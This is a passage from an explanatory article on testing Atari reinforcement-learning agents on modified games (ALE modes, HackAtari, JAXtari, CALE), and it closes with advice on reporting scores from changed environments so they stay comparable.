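| Space Invaders, invisible invaders (mode 9) | 698.8 | 179.0 | 518.0 |
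| Breakout, hidden bricks (mode 12) | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Hero, starts at level 5 (mode 1) | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |

The last column is needed to interpret the one before it. In Freeway's mode 1, the score fell from 31.4 to 0.2, but DQN trained in that mode reached only 4.8, so most of the drop comes from the mode being harder for DQN rather than from a failure to generalise. Space Invaders with moving shields is better evidence of poor generalisation. DQN could learn that mode as well as the default, yet agents trained on the default scored only about a third as much in it as agents trained there. In Freeway's mode 4, which has the same vehicles as the default, agents trained on the default scored about half as much as those trained in that mode.

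The table also shows why scores from different flavours cannot be mixed. DQN trained on Space Invaders with moving shields scored 8% more than DQN trained on the default. If a paper tested a new method with moving shields but copied DQN's score from the default game, the method would appear 8% better even if it were no better. In Hero, the same comparison would make an equally good method look more than six times worse.

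Farebrother and colleagues also tested the Freeway agents every 500,000 frames during training on the default flavour. In the two mode 1 flavours, the agents' scores rose at first and then fell, while their scores on the default kept improving. Testing only on the default would not have shown that the agents were getting worse at closely related versions of the game.

Zero-shot tests can also understate what an agent has learned. The agents trained on the default game scored 0.2 in Freeway's mode 1, and 22.5 after another 50 million frames of practice there. Agents trained only in mode 1 for 100 million frames reached 7.5, so the earlier training helped. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the pretrained agents began with a bias toward moving up, which helps in a mode where points are rare and may explain part of the gain. They made the comparison fair by giving both groups the same total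 number of frames, including those spent on the default game.

### HackAtari and simpler games

A lower score in a harder mode is ambiguous, because people also do worse when a game gets harder. HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on at least 33 Atari games, mostly avoids this by making games easier or leaving their difficulty unchanged, so a person who can play the original should do at least as well on these variants. It changes values in the console's memory while the game runs, for example to remove an enemy or change an object's colour.

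*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) used HackAtari to test agents trained only on the standard games. The agents' performance dropped systematically, even on versions that are easier for people to play.

In Kangaroo, the variants can expose agents that have learned a shortcut. The player is a mother kangaroo who must climb to her baby at the top of the screen, avoiding or punching monkeys on the way. Agents can instead learn to stay on the first floor and punch monkeys for points. One HackAtari variant removes the monkeys, which makes the climb easier. An agent that has learned to climb should benefit, while one that has learned only to punch loses its source of points.

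This is strong evidence about the policies but weaker evidence about the learning algorithms. If every car an agent has seen comes in the same few colours, nothing in its training shows that colour is irrelevant, whereas people know this before they start playing. To compare how well learning algorithms handle such changes, a researcher could train them all on several variants and test them on others, so that the training at least contains evidence of what can change.

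### JAXtari's rewritten games

HackAtari can change only what the game keeps in memory, so it can remove Kangaroo's monkeys but cannot move its ladders, whose positions are not stored there. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting the games as ordinary source code that runs on a graphics processor. A researcher can then alter rules, speeds, images or rewards by editing a few lines. The October 2026 paper covers 45 games and reports detailed results on 15.

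A rewritten game may differ from the original by accident, so the team checked each one in four stages:

1. A language model read the Farama Foundation's documentation and the original game manuals, and wrote a specification of the controls, rules and scoring.
2. A second language model compared the new code with the specification, looking for missing rules and for code that no rule explained.
3. People checked the matched code, and played the original beside the new version to settle each unexplained item.
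4. The team trained PPO on both versions and compared the learning curves.

In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, the second stage revealed a rule missing from the specification. Reversing the direction of a floe normally removes one block from the igloo, but in the new code it removed none once the igloo was complete. Human players confirmed that the original game does the same.

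The procedure is better at finding extra rules than missing ones. If the original has a quirk that neither the manual nor the new code contains, the first two stages cannot detect it. The fourth stage might, but its standard is loose. Delfosse and colleagues report similar learning curves and final scores "in the same order of magnitude", which can describe two scores that differ by a factor of three. The comparison used three seeds and 10 million decisions per run.

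JAXtari scores should therefore not go in a table of ALE scores. Delfosse and colleagues say the software is not a drop-in substitute for exact emulation, and it does not include ALE's modes and difficulties. Their reported experiments also turned sticky actions off and ended training episodes at each lost life, so the results would not be comparable with those obtained under the 2017 recommendations even if the games were copied perfectly.

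To measure the effect of a modification, Delfosse and colleagues calculate

performance change = [(*S*ₘ − *R*ₘ) − (*S*ₒ − *R*ₒ)] / |*S*ₒ − *R*ₒ|,

where *S* is the agent's score, *R* is the score of random play, and the subscripts stand for the modified and original games. Suppose an agent scores 210 in the original, where random play scores 10, and 60 in the modified game, where random play scores 20. Its margin over random play shrinks from 200 to 40, a performance change of −0.8. Zero would mean that the margin had not changed.

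PPO agents trained on the unmodified games had negative values for most modifications. In several games, agents failed even when a change only altered the images or made the game simpler. Without sticky actions, some of the agents may have relied partly on memorised action sequences, which a change in the game's movements would disrupt. Memorisation doesn't explain the failures after purely visual changes, because the same sequences would still work.

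The formula does not account for how many points the modified game makes available. One JAXtari modification removes every opposing car from Enduro, where the player scores by overtaking them. No agent could score there, so any agent that beat random play in the original would get −1, however well it drove. Another deducts 500 points for destroying a police car with dynamite in Bank Heist, so an agent that learned to use dynamite under the old rules would lose points for using it. Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation. They ask researchers to distinguish between changes in appearance, movement and reward, and between simpler and harder variants. Training a baseline on the variant, as in the flavour experiments, would show what score was possible.

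### What is left of the case for fixed tests

These results strengthen the objection that years of tuning on a fixed benchmark can produce agents that are good at it and little else. Castro notes that researchers increasingly regard ALE as saturated, because gains are hard to find and some agents exceed the usual human reference even with the small Atari 100k budget. Castro concedes that ALE might have outlived its usefulness if the aim were only to play Atari games well, but argues for using it to learn how and why agents behave as they do, with experiments that test hypotheses about particular games instead of ranking algorithms.

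This is a good argument against reporting only the standard score, but it doesn't justify comparing a score from a changed game with one from the original. The tests in this section all depend on a fixed original, because a drop from 698.8 to 258.9 is meaningful only if readers know which game produced the first number. SMAC's maintainers likewise forbid changes to the opponent's difficulty in scored tests, and SMACv2's new battles have their own name.

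Variants can also bring back the researcher's bias that ALE avoids by using commercial games. The console's own modes avoid it too, but the HackAtari and JAXtari modifications do not, since researchers wrote them, often to expose a suspected weakness. With hundreds of variants available, a researcher could also easily find a few on which a new method beats its baseline. Extending a familiar benchmark rather than building a new one, as Castro prefers, reduces this risk but does not remove it. Choosing the variants before seeing any results, and reporting all of them, protects against it more directly.

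### Continuous actions as a separate extension

*CALE* (2024) shows how to extend a benchmark without changing the original. It lets an agent push the joystick by any amount, but uses the same emulator and games as ALE. The agent chooses three numbers, which set how far to push the stick, in which direction, and whether to fire. The software then converts them into one of the usual 18 inputs.

The conversion depends on a threshold between 0 and 1. If the agent pushes the stick 0.61 of the way at an angle of 145 degrees, the stick is 0.50 to the left of centre and 0.35 above it. With a threshold of 0.3, the game receives "up-left". With 0.4 it receives "left", and with 0.6 it receives nothing. At 0.9 the agent cannot send a diagonal input, because a stick pushed fully into a corner moves only 0.71 along each axis. Higher thresholds lowered agents' scores in the CALE experiments, which used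 0.5 for the main results. A paper that uses continuous actions has to report the threshold.

The shared emulator allows a direct comparison between agents with continuous and discrete actions. But continuous agents cannot use the minimal action set, so it is fairer to compare them with discrete agents that use all 18 actions.

The first results also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of the action space. SAC, an algorithm designed for continuous control, scored far below DQN after 200 million frames. A discrete version of SAC, running on ordinary ALE, did much worse than the continuous one, so continuous actions alone cannot explain the gap. The more likely cause is tuning, because researchers had tuned DQN for Atari but nobody had tuned SAC for CALE. The shorter action lists don't explain the pattern either. SAC beat DQN in Bowling, matched it in Pong and trailed it in Space Invaders,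 although all three games have six actions in their minimal sets.

### Reporting a modified environment

In ALE, the mode, the difficulty and continuous actions are all arguments that a researcher passes when creating the environment. The identifier "ALE/Freeway-v5" is the same for all 16 flavours, so a paper that gives only the identifier does not show that the game was changed. A researcher who changes a game on purpose can keep the results usable as follows:

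1. Report the score on the unmodified game first, under a standard protocol, so that readers can check the agent against earlier work.
2. Give the variant its own name and its own column, such as "Freeway, mode 4, difficulty 0", and never average its scores with those of the original.
3. State before the experiment whether the change should make the game easier, harder or neither, and why.
4. Change one thing at a time. In Space Invaders, the default-trained DQN scored 258.9 with moving shields and 140.4 with moving shields and a wider cannon. Because Farebrother and colleagues tested both flavours, readers can see what the wider cannon added. The second score alone would have left the two changes tangled together.
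5. Run every baseline on the variant. Include random play and an agent trained on the variant from scratch, and say whether the tested agents had any further training there.
6. Keep the action set, frame skip, sticky actions and episode limit the same in both games, unless one of them is the change under test.
7. Publish the code for the variant and a log of each run. JAXtari's scripts record the environment, the modification, the type of observation, the agent, the seed, the score, the episode length, and the software and hardware.

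In Freeway, DQN scored 31.4 on the default flavour (mode 0, difficulty 0) after 50 million frames, averaged over five runs. The same agents scored 15.8 in mode 4, difficulty 0, without further training, while DQN trained from scratch in that setting scored 29.9.
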